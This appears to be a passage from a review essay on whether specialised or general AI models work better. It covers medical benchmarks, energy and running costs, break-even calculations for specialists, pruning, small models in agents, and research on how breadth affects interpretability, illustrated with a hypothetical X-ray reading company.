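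MedGemma allows a cleaner test because Google made it by further training Gemma 3, a general model, on medical data, and both models come in the same sizes. Google reported that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered about 75% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with about 88% for the MedGemma of the same size. For the 4-billion-parameter versions, the score rose from about 51% to about 64%. These gains of about 13 points are large, though some of the improvement may come from practice with exam-style questions rather than better medical knowledge.

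Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more powerful general model, scored 97.4% in the NYU study. The two teams ran the test differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest how both sides of the argument can find support. Medical training made a given model much better at medical questions, yet a stronger model without that training still scored higher. Comparing only the small specialist with the large generalist hides the gain from medical training and could make specialisation look ineffective.

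MedGemma started as a general model and kept most of what it had learned, so its scores show the value of adding medical training to a broad base, but not how a model trained only on medicine would perform. To test that, a developer would have to train a medical model from scratch with the same size and computation, and would soon run short of medical text.

A company can run a more affordable version of this test on its own product. It would build four systems from one base model: the plain model, the model with extra medical training, the model with a medical library to search, and the model with both. The same doctors would mark all four systems' answers to the same questions. If the library alone produced most of the gain, the company could switch to a better general model every few months and keep its advantage. If the extra training produced most of the gain, the company would have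 to repeat that training for each new base model.

### When broad pretraining loses to simple arithmetic

Medicine suits general language models unusually well, because much of its knowledge exists as text and developers of general models have already collected a great deal of it. That advantage is missing in one area of biology. Several groups have pretrained large models on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells, hoping this broad training would help the models predict what happens when a scientist turns the activity of particular genes up or down.

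Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested this in 2025 with five such models and two other neural networks. For experiments that changed two genes at once, the simplest method they compared with the models added the effects of changing each gene alone. If changing the first gene raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and changing the second lowers it by 0.5, this method predicts a rise of 1.5. None of the large models predicted the results better than this sum, even though it assumes that the two genes don't interact.

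Part of the trouble seems to have been that the pretraining data was broad in the wrong way. The researchers also built simple linear models on top of different kinds of pretraining. Pretraining on ordinary cells helped only slightly more than starting from random numbers, while pretraining on other experiments that had altered genes helped more. Data from millions of undisturbed cells is apparently of little use for predicting what follows a disturbance. For the X-ray company, the equivalent might be a huge archive of healthy scans with almost no collapsed lungs.

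Large models may still outperform formulas on other problems in biology, and they may improve as laboratories produce more of the relevant experiments. But a developer who compares a broad model only with other elaborate models could easily miss that simple addition outperforms all of them.

### What decides the winner

Which type of system works better depends first on the kind of question. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a US research centre and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as a drug dose, but asks a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Looking up a dose depends on finding the right document, while a tricky case requires reasoning about a patient who may not match any document. NOHARM's results count against dividing the work strictly this way, because its cases were full consultations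 and the clinical products still did better.

The specialist's supply of data also matters, especially data that general developers can't easily get. Medical textbooks and journals give OpenEvidence only a limited advantage over a general model with web search. The data from its users is harder to replicate. Doctors in the United States send it more than a million questions a day, from which the company learns what they ask and where its answers fall short. A general developer also receives medical questions, but they are mixed with other questions and often come from patients. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's success to this sort of tailoring to its users, and stress that general models can do the same job.

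One of the NYU study's reviewers argued that general models were doing better partly because their developers invest enormous sums and release new versions faster than the makers of medical models can. The reviewer added that specialised training may start to show its value if that progress slows. The research team accepted the point and described its results as a snapshot.

A specialist can avoid matching that spending by licensing a general model and adding its own library, training and checks. It then benefits from improvements that others pay for, but must retest its product whenever the base model changes. As this approach gets cheaper, it makes less sense to treat "specialised" and "general" as rival kinds of system. OpenEvidence and UpToDate may already work this way, but neither publishes enough about its base model for outsiders to tell.

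## Measurements of energy, price and running cost

Two systems can read scans equally well while one costs many times more to run. The total cost includes training, computation, upkeep and testing. A developer pays for training once per version and for computation every time someone uses the system. Upkeep covers retraining, servers and the engineers who maintain them. A system that offers more tasks needs more testing.

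One network that learns ten tasks may take less energy to train than ten separate networks, but more energy for each answer. Which matters more depends on how much people use the system. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) estimated both amounts for BLOOMz-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Training and fine-tuning took about 59,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and each query took about 0.0001 kWh, so the queries would use more energy than training did after roughly 590 million of them. A chatbot that answers 10 million queries a day would reach that total in two months. The X-ray company, at a million scans a year, would need almost six centuries, so it should be more concerned with the energy used in training, unless someone else has already paid for that.

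### The same task on specialised and general models

The main part of Luccioni's study compared the energy use of specialised and general models. The team measured 88 models on ten tasks. On three of those tasks, they compared models fine-tuned for one job with eight general models, four from Google's Flan-T5 family and four from BLOOMz. Each model processed 1,000 examples from each dataset, one at a time, and the team repeated every run ten times. They ran everything in one region with one electricity supply, so grams of carbon dioxide are a fair stand-in for energy.

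| Task | Specialised models (grams per 1,000 queries) | General models (grams per 1,000 queries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.32 (a BERT model) | 2.66 (Flan-T5-XL), 4.67 (BLOOMz-7B) |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 0.70 (a larger BERT model) | 2.36 (Flan-T5-base), 2.34 (BLOOMz-560M) |
| Summarising | 4–10 | 20–30 |

In the first two rows, the general models used roughly 3 to 15 times as much energy as the specialised ones. On one set of science questions, the general models emitted about 30 times as much as the most efficient specialised models (10 grams compared with 0.3).

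Luccioni and colleagues attribute this gap to the form of the output. A specialised classifier computes a score for each of two categories, while a general model has to generate the word "positive" or "negative" from its entire vocabulary. The gap is smaller for summarising, where both kinds of model have to generate text. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to size, because the specialised summarisers had at most 600 million parameters and the general models had up to 11 billion.

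The second row is better evidence, because the general models there were small. Flan-T5-base has 222 million parameters, fewer than the BERT model it was compared with, but used over three times as much energy. Even this compares a model that selects an answer with one that writes it. A developer can add a classifier that uses little energy to a broadly trained network. BERT is an example, since its developers pretrained it on general text before anyone fine-tuned it for one job. The extra energy may also have improved accuracy, since the general models were more accurate on average at classifying text.

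*Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) reports a much wider gap. The researchers, who work for the German Environment Agency, compared ways of sorting public comments about a nuclear waste site into 14 categories. They had only 378 comments, so they trained simple statistical classifiers on half and tested them on the other half, using ten different splits. They gave eleven language models the same test comments with instructions but no examples.

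A linear classifier was the most accurate system. The classifier that used the least energy also scored higher than several of the language models. Energy use for the same 189 comments varied by a factor of more than a million. The models that reasoned at length before answering used the most energy and scored lower than the ordinary language models.

Zschache and Hartwig acknowledge that fine-tuning or a few worked examples might have helped the language models. The winning linear classifier also benefited from broad training, because its input came from a 278-million-parameter network pretrained on text in many languages. That network turned each comment into 768 numbers, which the classifier used to categorise it. So the best result came from combining a broadly trained network with a classifier for one narrow task, similar to the X-ray company's option of fine-tuning a general model.

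### What drives energy use in newer models

Many general models now write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, a mode that developers call thinking. This can affect energy use more than the number of tasks a model offers. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models and found that solving problems with thinking on took 25 times as much energy per response as ordinary conversation. The ratio was almost as high within a single model, Qwen 3 32B:

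| | Conversation | Problem solving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens written per response | 627 | 7,035 |
| Most responses the chip could handle at once | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token (joules) | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Energy per response (joules) | 95 | 2,192 |

The model wrote 11 times as many tokens when solving problems, and each token took twice as much energy. Long responses fill the chip's memory, so it can work on fewer of them at once and produces less output for the power it uses.

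In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran 86 models through seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and tool use. Turning on thinking in the same model multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. It raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, but the score fell in eight of 44 comparisons. Some of those drops came from models that reached the output length limit before finishing.

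A model's energy use correlated more strongly with the number of tokens it wrote (rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.79) than with the number of parameters it used per token (0.28 to 0.52). Granite-4.2-30b with thinking on scored 77.6 and used an average of 1,307 watt-hours (Wh) per test, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B with thinking off scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh. Both are general models, so a developer who chooses the right degree of specialisation can still use 27 times as much energy as necessary.

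Model size still affects energy use, however. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a preliminary benchmark on consumer hardware, measured 3,590 joules per prompt for a 4-billion-parameter model with thinking on and 98.6 joules for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers attribute the difference to thinking, but by their figures the larger model wrote only about four times as many tokens. It also used over nine times as much energy per token, about what one would expect from a model eight times the size.

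da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025), in *Small is Sufficient*, estimated what would happen if everyone chose models by size. If users picked a smaller model that did each task nearly as well as the best one, worldwide AI energy use would fall by 27.8%. If they always picked the best model, it would rise by 111%. In translation, a model with 738 million parameters scored 32.0 and used 111 joules, while one with 11 billion scored 32.1 and used 442.

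The worldwide totals are rough, because the team inferred how much people use each model from downloads and website visits. Possible savings ranged from 1% to 98% depending on the task. The study compares small and large models for the same job, so it supports using smaller models but does not show that a model should do fewer things.

Energy is also a poor guide to price. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Google, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 Wh, including idle machines and data-centre overheads, which is about $0.00005 of electricity at $0.20 per kWh. Yang and Armour estimated that a company would pay $24,000–34,000 for chips to match the output of one high-end workstation card, and $500–1,700 a year for the electricity to run them. Halving the energy per answer saves a lot of money mainly when the same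 change lets a company buy fewer chips.

### Why breadth need not raise the cost of each use

If a model uses all its parameters for every token, having ten times as many parameters means about ten times the computation per token. Many large models avoid this with a design called mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component selects only a few to run for each token. An expert needn't correspond to a subject such as law or medicine.

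Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which Alibaba released in 2026, has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them, or 8%, for each token. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion. A developer can therefore add capacity for new skills without much more computation per token.

Chung and colleagues measured the effect within the Qwen 3 family. A model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. But inactive parameters still take up memory. A model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy per token than the 32-billion model because it needed more chips to hold its parameters.

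A router reduces cost at the level of whole requests. It sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. With invented prices of $0.0005 for a query to the small model and $0.01 for the large one, a system that sends 80% of its queries to the small model pays

0.8 × $0.0005 + 0.2 × $0.01 = $0.0024

per query on average, a saving of 76%. The router's own cost would reduce this a little. Its mistakes may matter more, because a hard case that looks easy will go to the model less able to handle it.

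Sharing one model among many users also lowers the training energy per query. If people send BLOOMz-7B a million queries over its lifetime, its training adds about 59 Wh to each one. Over 10 billion queries, training adds 0.006 Wh to each, compared with about 0.1 Wh to run the model. A general model attracts more kinds of user, so it is more likely to reach 10 billion queries.

More users also keep the chips busier. Chung and colleagues found that handling more requests at once could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. A chatbot with users around the world can always keep its chips busy, but a hospital's own X-ray reader may sit idle most of the night, so it could cost more per scan than the chatbot even if it has fewer parameters.

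New kinds of input increase energy use more directly. In the same study, requests with an image used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text alone, and requests with video used 1.3 to 15 times as much. For the smaller models, this was partly because ordinary processors couldn't prepare the images fast enough to keep the AI chips busy. Only requests that contain an image or video use this extra energy. The researchers used separate text-only models for the text requests, so their figures don't show whether the ability to read images increases the energy needed to answer a text question.

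### When a specialist pays for itself

A specialist costs money to build and then saves money on every query. The number of queries it needs to pay for itself is

cost to build / (price per query of the general model − price per query of the specialist)

As an illustration, suppose a specialist costs $20,000 to build and $0.0005 per query to run, and a general model costs $0.01 per query. The specialist saves $0.0095 each time, so it breaks even after about 2.1 million queries. The result is very sensitive to the general model's price:

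| Price of the general model per query | Queries needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| $0.037 | About 550,000 |
| $0.01 | About 2.1 million |
| $0.005 | About 4.4 million |
| $0.002 | About 13 million |
| $0.001 | 40 million |
| $0.0005 or less | Never |

The first row shows what the query would cost if the general model needed thinking to do the job and its price rose 3.7 times, as energy use did in Yang and Armour's measurements.

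Falling prices for the general model weaken the financial case for the specialist more than the table suggests, because they fall while the company is still recovering the specialist's cost. At 100,000 queries a month and constant prices, the company breaks even after 21 months. If the general model's price falls steadily by half each year, the company never breaks even. Its total saving peaks at about $13,900 after a little over four years, when the general model has become as cheap as the specialist. At 200,000 queries a month, the company would still break even with falling prices, but after about 17 months instead of 10 or 11.

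Upkeep can have a similar effect. At 100,000 queries a month and constant prices, the specialist saves $11,400 a year. If retraining and maintenance cost $6,000 a year, the company takes 44 months to break even.

The available measurements differ widely, which makes it hard to judge how fast the cost of a general model will fall. Google reported that the energy for its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in one year. If a price of $0.01 fell by the same factor, it would be below the specialist's price within a year. But Google measured energy on its own service, and a company can keep such savings as profit. Better chips alone seem to bring much smaller gains. Chung and colleagues compared Nvidia's H100 with the newer B200 and found a median energy saving of 35% on language models at similar speeds.

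Answers are getting longer. When Yang and Armour let four models exceed the usual limit of 32,000 tokens, the models scored 6 to 25 points higher on contest mathematics and programming but used up to 6.1 times as much energy. A good answer can therefore become more expensive even as the price per token falls. To calculate its break-even point, the company needs the price of an answer that is good enough for its task.

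*هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* (Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, 2026), the Arabic edition of a Financial Times column, describes how the legal AI company Harvey fine-tuned a cheap Chinese model on its own correct answers to legal tasks. The model's performance rose by about 40%, matching the leading general models at one eleventh of the cost. But Anthropic had released a new general model a few days before Harvey published the result, and it outperformed Harvey's model.

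The investment firm Bridgewater may have a more durable advantage. It fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on how its own investors work through problems, which outside developers can't see. Accuracy was below 80% with written instructions from its experts, and fine-tuning raised it to 85%. The fine-tuned model made about 30% fewer errors than the leading general models, at one fourteenth of the cost.

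Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor don't break these costs down, so the ratios may leave out the experts' time, which was probably expensive. Harvey's case also shows that a cheaper model can still save money after it loses its lead in quality, because if it was good enough for a law firm's routine work before the new release, it still is.

### Making a narrow model from a general one

A developer can also make a smaller specialist from a general model. Pruning removes parts of the trained network. Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, including the probability the large one assigns to each possible answer, which is more informative than the correct answer alone.

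Michaud and colleagues, whose parity networks had needed broad training to learn a hard task, compared both methods with training a small network from scratch. They started with a network of two 1,200-neuron layers that recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They then counted how many neurons and training examples each method needed to reach 97% accuracy on a narrower task, recognising only the even digits.

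They tried two forms of pruning. The first estimates how much the error on the narrow task would change without each neuron, removes the neurons with the smallest estimates, and retrains what is left. The second adds a penalty during training:

penalty = λ × the sum, over all neurons, of √(the sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5λ, and one whose weights are all zero adds nothing. Training therefore tends to push all the weights of some neurons to zero, and the developer can then delete those neurons.

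Both forms needed fewer neurons or examples than distillation or training from scratch. Distillation and training from scratch couldn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons, but aggressive pruning could. But the penalty method was very sensitive to its settings, so a developer might need several attempts to get it to work.

Michaud and colleagues then made a specialist in Python code from Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model from Meta with about a billion parameters. Removing neurons reduced its performance at first, but a little further training on Python restored it. For a given final size and amount of training data, the pruned models did much better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. The researchers call this finding tentative.

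The comparison favours pruning because the pruned models kept some of the weights Meta had already paid to train, while the distilled models started from random weights. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining the small network before distillation considerably improved the results. A developer who can download a general model for free benefits from its pretraining, but the result doesn't show that building a general model and pruning it is cheaper than building a specialist directly.

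Most surprisingly, they found that after a moderate amount of retraining, randomly pruned models performed about as well as those that had lost only the lowest-scoring parts. Apparently the network didn't keep its knowledge of Python in a separate set of neurons, or at least not one that could be found using the scores. This simplifies pruning, since developers can skip the scoring, but it also makes the scores a poor guide to which skills have been removed.

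In the parity networks too, when the team pruned a network to keep one composite task and remove another, a little retraining often partly restored the unwanted task. Applying the penalty before pruning prevented this. But the team tested its digit and Python models only on the narrow task, so the results don't show what else those models could still do. That may not matter to a company that only wants a lower bill, but it would to one that needs a system with no other abilities. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning method was simple and that they didn't tune the language-model experiments thoroughly, so better methods could change the ranking.

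### Small models inside agents

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a job in several steps, often by calling other software. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models should do most of this work. It defines a small model as one that runs quickly enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

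They argue that an agent uses only a small part of what a large model can do. The agent's developers write long instructions that confine the model to a few repetitive jobs, such as extracting a date or filling in a form, and the surrounding software requires the output in one exact format. A small model trained only on that format should therefore make fewer mistakes than a model trained on many formats, which may occasionally produce the wrong one.

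They point to examples such as xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. Newer general models have long since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but the argument depends only on small models being good enough for simple steps, so a better large model doesn't refute it.

The authors work for Nvidia, the chip maker, but say the views are their own. Nvidia has an interest in both large and small models, because it sells the data-centre chips that run large ones and the consumer cards that run small ones. Still, two of the paper's seven examples of capable small models are Nvidia's, and so are the programs the paper recommends for running them.

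Belcak and colleagues claim that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They cite other publications for this and did not measure it themselves. The claim is roughly plausible for models that use all their parameters. In Zschache and Hartwig's test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used one seventh of the energy of the 72-billion version, and its accuracy was 0.07 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Luccioni and colleagues compared BLOOMz-7B with a related model of 176 billion parameters and found a 40-fold difference, though the larger model's figure included the overhead of running it as an online service. The saving would probably be much smaller when compared with a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion active parameters.

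The best objection is that using many small models can leave chips idle. A company with twenty small specialised models has to predict demand for each one, and some will have no work while others have a queue. A large shared model evens out that demand. The company must also pay engineers to run its own models, a cost that simple price comparisons tend to omit. Belcak and colleagues expect better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure to help, but they concede that the question is still open and depends on the case.

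They would still use a large model for the steps that need one. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that recommends small models as the default, likewise reserves large models for complex reasoning, very long documents and judgements where safety is at stake. Such safety judgements could make up a large share of the X-ray company's work.

Belcak and colleagues describe how to convert an existing agent from a large model to several small ones. The developer records the requests the agent sends to its large model, removes private information, and groups similar requests. The developer then chooses a small model for each group and fine-tunes it, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. A hospital may not permit the recording, and rare tasks may never produce enough examples. The developer also has to retrain the small models as users' requests change, so the savings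 per query must cover the cost of maintaining all of them.

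## Studies of whether broader models are harder to interpret

A hospital may want to know why its system reported a tumour, but several things could stop it from finding out. The company may keep its training data and design secret, as the makers of the clinical chatbots do, though a narrow system can be just as secret as a broad one. The system may also behave in ways that nobody predicted, which behavioural tests can investigate. More fundamentally, even the company's engineers, who can inspect every parameter, may be unable to work out how the network got from the image to the finding.

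Michaud and colleagues suggest that the internals of narrow AI systems may be easier to understand than those of broader ones, but they don't test this.

### How one neuron comes to mean several things

A neuron in a network produces a number for each input. Ideally, each neuron would respond to one feature, meaning a property of the input such as the edge of a rib, but many neurons respond to several unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen when a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap, which the paper calls superposition.

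"Toy Models of Superposition" describes tiny networks trained to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

The two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Each feature is an arrow from the centre of a regular pentagon to one of its corners, and the network detects a feature by measuring how far the point lies in that arrow's direction. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart, so each picks up 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) of the other. Arrows that aren't neighbours are 144° apart, which gives −0.81.

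If the five features were findings on a chest X-ray, in this order around the pentagon, the readings would be:

| In the scan | Collapsed lung | Pacemaker | Broken rib | Fluid | Enlarged heart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed lung only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Pacemaker and enlarged heart | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

The network turns negative readings into zero. It can also subtract 0.31 from every reading, which removes the false ones in the first row but reduces the true one to 0.69. This subtraction doesn't correct the second row, where the strongest reading is for a collapsed lung that the patient doesn't have. But if each finding appears independently in a tenth of scans, this pair appears together in only one scan in a hundred, so accepting the rare mistake can be better than ignoring three findings altogether.

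Individual neurons are harder for a researcher to interpret. Suppose the arrow for a collapsed lung points along the first neuron's axis. The second neuron then produces 0.95 for a pacemaker and 0.59 for a broken rib, so a reading of 0.59 could mean a broken rib or a faint pacemaker. In this case the researcher can tell them apart by reading both neurons, but only if they already know about the pentagon.

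### Why breadth might matter

There is a limit to how far apart the arrows can be. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the standard result for arrows of length 1. If a layer has fewer dimensions than features, then, averaged over the features,

squared overlap per feature ≥ (number of features / width) − 1

where width is the number of dimensions. For the pentagon this is 5/2 − 1 = 1.5. The actual figure is 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², which is also 1.5, so no other arrangement of five arrows on a flat sheet has less total overlap.

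Suppose the X-ray reader stores 500 features in a layer of width 100, and the company teaches it 500 more from other kinds of scan:

| Features | Width | Least squared overlap per feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 100 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 4 |

The new features more than double the overlap if the width stays the same, and doubling the width cancels the increase. So superposition predicts that adding tasks makes a network harder to interpret only if its width grows more slowly than the number of features. A new task that reuses the old features would add little overlap even if the width stayed the same.

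Which features overlap also matters. Shi and colleagues note that features which rarely occur together can share a dimension with little effect on performance, and broad training supplies many such features. For example, a broken rib and a French verb rarely appear in the same input, so a network could store both on the same neurons with almost no loss of accuracy. Anyone examining those neurons would then struggle to tell what they represent. If that happens, broad training could make a network harder to interpret without noticeably lowering its test scores.

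Extra width may not help as much as the table suggests. In Elhage's toy networks, doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned, so the ratio of features to width stayed the same. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the same kind of toy model as moving from a partial phase, in which it drops some features, to a full phase, in which it represents them all. Extra width is sure to reduce the minimum overlap only in the full phase, because the model then has no more features to add.

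Part of what a language model must store is its vocabulary. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that these models represent over 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. By the formula above, the squared overlap for 50,000 tokens is at least 49 per token at width 1,000 and 11.5 at width 4,000. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition, in line with a toy model in which doubling the width roughly halves the squared overlap between two features. A larger general model may therefore keep its tokens further apart than a smaller one. But they studied geometry and loss, and didn't test whether people could interpret the representations.

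Neurons can have mixed meanings for reasons other than superposition. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they can appear even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues trace some cases to the random starting point of training and to the penalties that developers use to keep parameters small. A company could therefore build a specialised system with plenty of neurons and still find some that it can't interpret.

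### Larger models and broader data

An early test of the effect of scale used human judges. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. They picked 84 units at random from each model. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

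People scored about 80% across the models when the examples were natural images. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old, so extra size hadn't made the units any easier to interpret.

Two of the comparisons come close to a test of breadth. For each of two network designs, Zimmermann and colleagues compared a version trained on the million images of ImageNet, a standard collection, with one trained on 400 million images from the web. The broader data made no practical difference. But the web-trained versions also differed in the number of training images and in their goal, which was matching pictures to captions, and either difference could have masked an effect of breadth. The 80% also comes from tests in which the new images were the most extreme examples available. People did far worse when the researchers chose less obvious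 ones.

All nine models are tiny by 2026 standards. The study is good evidence that greater size alone does not make a model interpretable, but weak evidence about the effect of breadth.

### Varying the number of tasks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) comes closest to changing only breadth. The researchers trained very small networks to imitate logic gates, such as AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. They then counted how many different explanations of its computation fitted each network. The count fell significantly as the number of gates per network rose from one to four, but going up to six made no clear difference.

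When there are fewer rival explanations, a researcher is less likely to settle on a wrong one. But the remaining explanations could still be harder to follow, and findings from a network with two inputs may not apply to an AI system used in a hospital.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares networks trained on one arithmetic task with networks trained on three, and finds that the solutions to several tasks overlap in the same weights (the parameters that connect neurons). It measures how training unfolds rather than how well people can interpret the trained networks.

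A network's design can greatly affect how easy it is to interpret, even when the range of tasks stays the same. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compared two versions of a 256-unit network that learned 11 cognitive tasks at once. The versions differed in the formula each unit applies to its input, and both scored above 95% on every task. For one pair of tasks with little in common, 74% of the units in one version responded mainly to a single task of the pair, compared with 30% in the other. A unit's role should therefore be much easier to identify in the first version.

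Some narrow networks do not use superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated that small networks need about 12 features to reverse a short sequence and 10 to sort one. When the team gave the networks fewer dimensions than that, performance collapsed instead of the features overlapping. This is probably because these tasks need the same features on almost every input, so overlapping features would interfere with one another. A chest X-ray reader is also narrow, but most findings are absent from most scans, a condition that favours superposition.

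Bereska and colleagues also varied the number of categories that image classifiers learned, from two to ten, along with the networks' width. This design could have tested the prediction about breadth, but they were studying the effect of training on deliberately misleading images and reported changes relative to each network's own starting point.

None of these studies varies breadth alone in a network of practical size and then tests how well people can interpret it. Better tools for such a study now exist. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) offers two families of related mathematical tasks that let an experimenter set the exact number of tasks.

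### Do varied tasks lead to a common solution?

The logic-gate result fits an argument that breadth should make networks *easier* to understand. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins (2024), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2*, argue that the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can perform it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, extend this to breadth, arguing that a representation that serves many tasks has to satisfy more requirements, so broad models should develop similar representations.

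Huh and his co-authors found that vision models which did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Vision and language models also became more alike as the language models improved, but their similarity reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. The researchers left open whether that counts as strong similarity.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) ran a controlled test of the idea on small networks that learned one, two or three tasks about places on a world map. The researchers compared networks that had no tasks in common, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Networks trained on two or three tasks scored around 0.85 in the later layers, substantially higher than networks trained on one. The single-task networks did their own tasks about as well, so skill doesn't explain the difference. The researchers call this partial evidence for the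 hypothesis.

They also found that after a network was trained on seven tasks, a simple projection of one layer's activity showed a recognisable map of the world, a more useful result for someone trying to interpret a network. A network trained on only one of the seven tasks had failed to learn it, much as happened with the hard parity task in Michaud's experiments. The researchers don't know why training on several tasks makes the map easier to see.

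For the X-ray company, adding CT scans might have a similar effect, because they show the same anatomy in another way. The result is little reason to add conversation, which has much less to do with the position of a lung.

Similar representations aren't necessarily easy to interpret. Rotating the pentagon by 30° leaves every overlap the same but makes both neurons respond to a new mixture of features. This kind of similarity score ignores such rotations, so two networks could get the maximum score and still have completely different neurons. In Michaud's parity networks, the entanglement of two skills varied widely with the random starting point, even though the tasks stayed the same. If broad models do converge, the main benefit may be that a method for interpreting one also works on another.

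### Paying for readability

A developer can design a model for readability instead of hoping that breadth will help or trying to avoid it. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

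The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices in Python code, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability, then counted the connections in the circuit that remained. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another registers its type, and a later step copies the type to the place where the text ends.

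The team predicted a failure by reading a circuit. One model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The team therefore expected a very long list to dilute the signal, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A hospital would probably find a warning like this more useful than a label on every neuron.

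Among models of the same total size, those with more zero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable remains difficult. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

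Breadth can't explain the 16-fold gap, because both kinds of model learned only Python. The ordinary models were already fairly narrow, and their circuits were still large. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning that a person can state, which isn't true of ordinary models. Making a model easier to interpret doesn't always reduce its performance. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) got clearer neurons without such a loss by steering training towards a different solution, though only in toy networks.

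A broad model can also have recognisable divisions. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) examined the inside of a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its parallel blocks for each token. Among the blocks that work on code, one deals mostly with Java and another with web pages. In mathematics, one handles geometry and another arithmetic and polynomials. Researchers can use a label like "Java" to find a relevant block, but the label doesn't explain how the block arrives at its output.

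Researchers can specialise the tool they use to interpret a model instead of the model itself. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, is a second network that redescribes a layer's activity as a long list of possible features, only a few of which are active at once. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained only on medical text reconstructed a model's activity better than those trained on broader data, and that their features matched clinical concepts more closely. A hospital that uses a model only for medicine may not need an explanation of its other abilities.

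Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders whose features had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A list of features from these tools can therefore look convincing without showing what the network computes.

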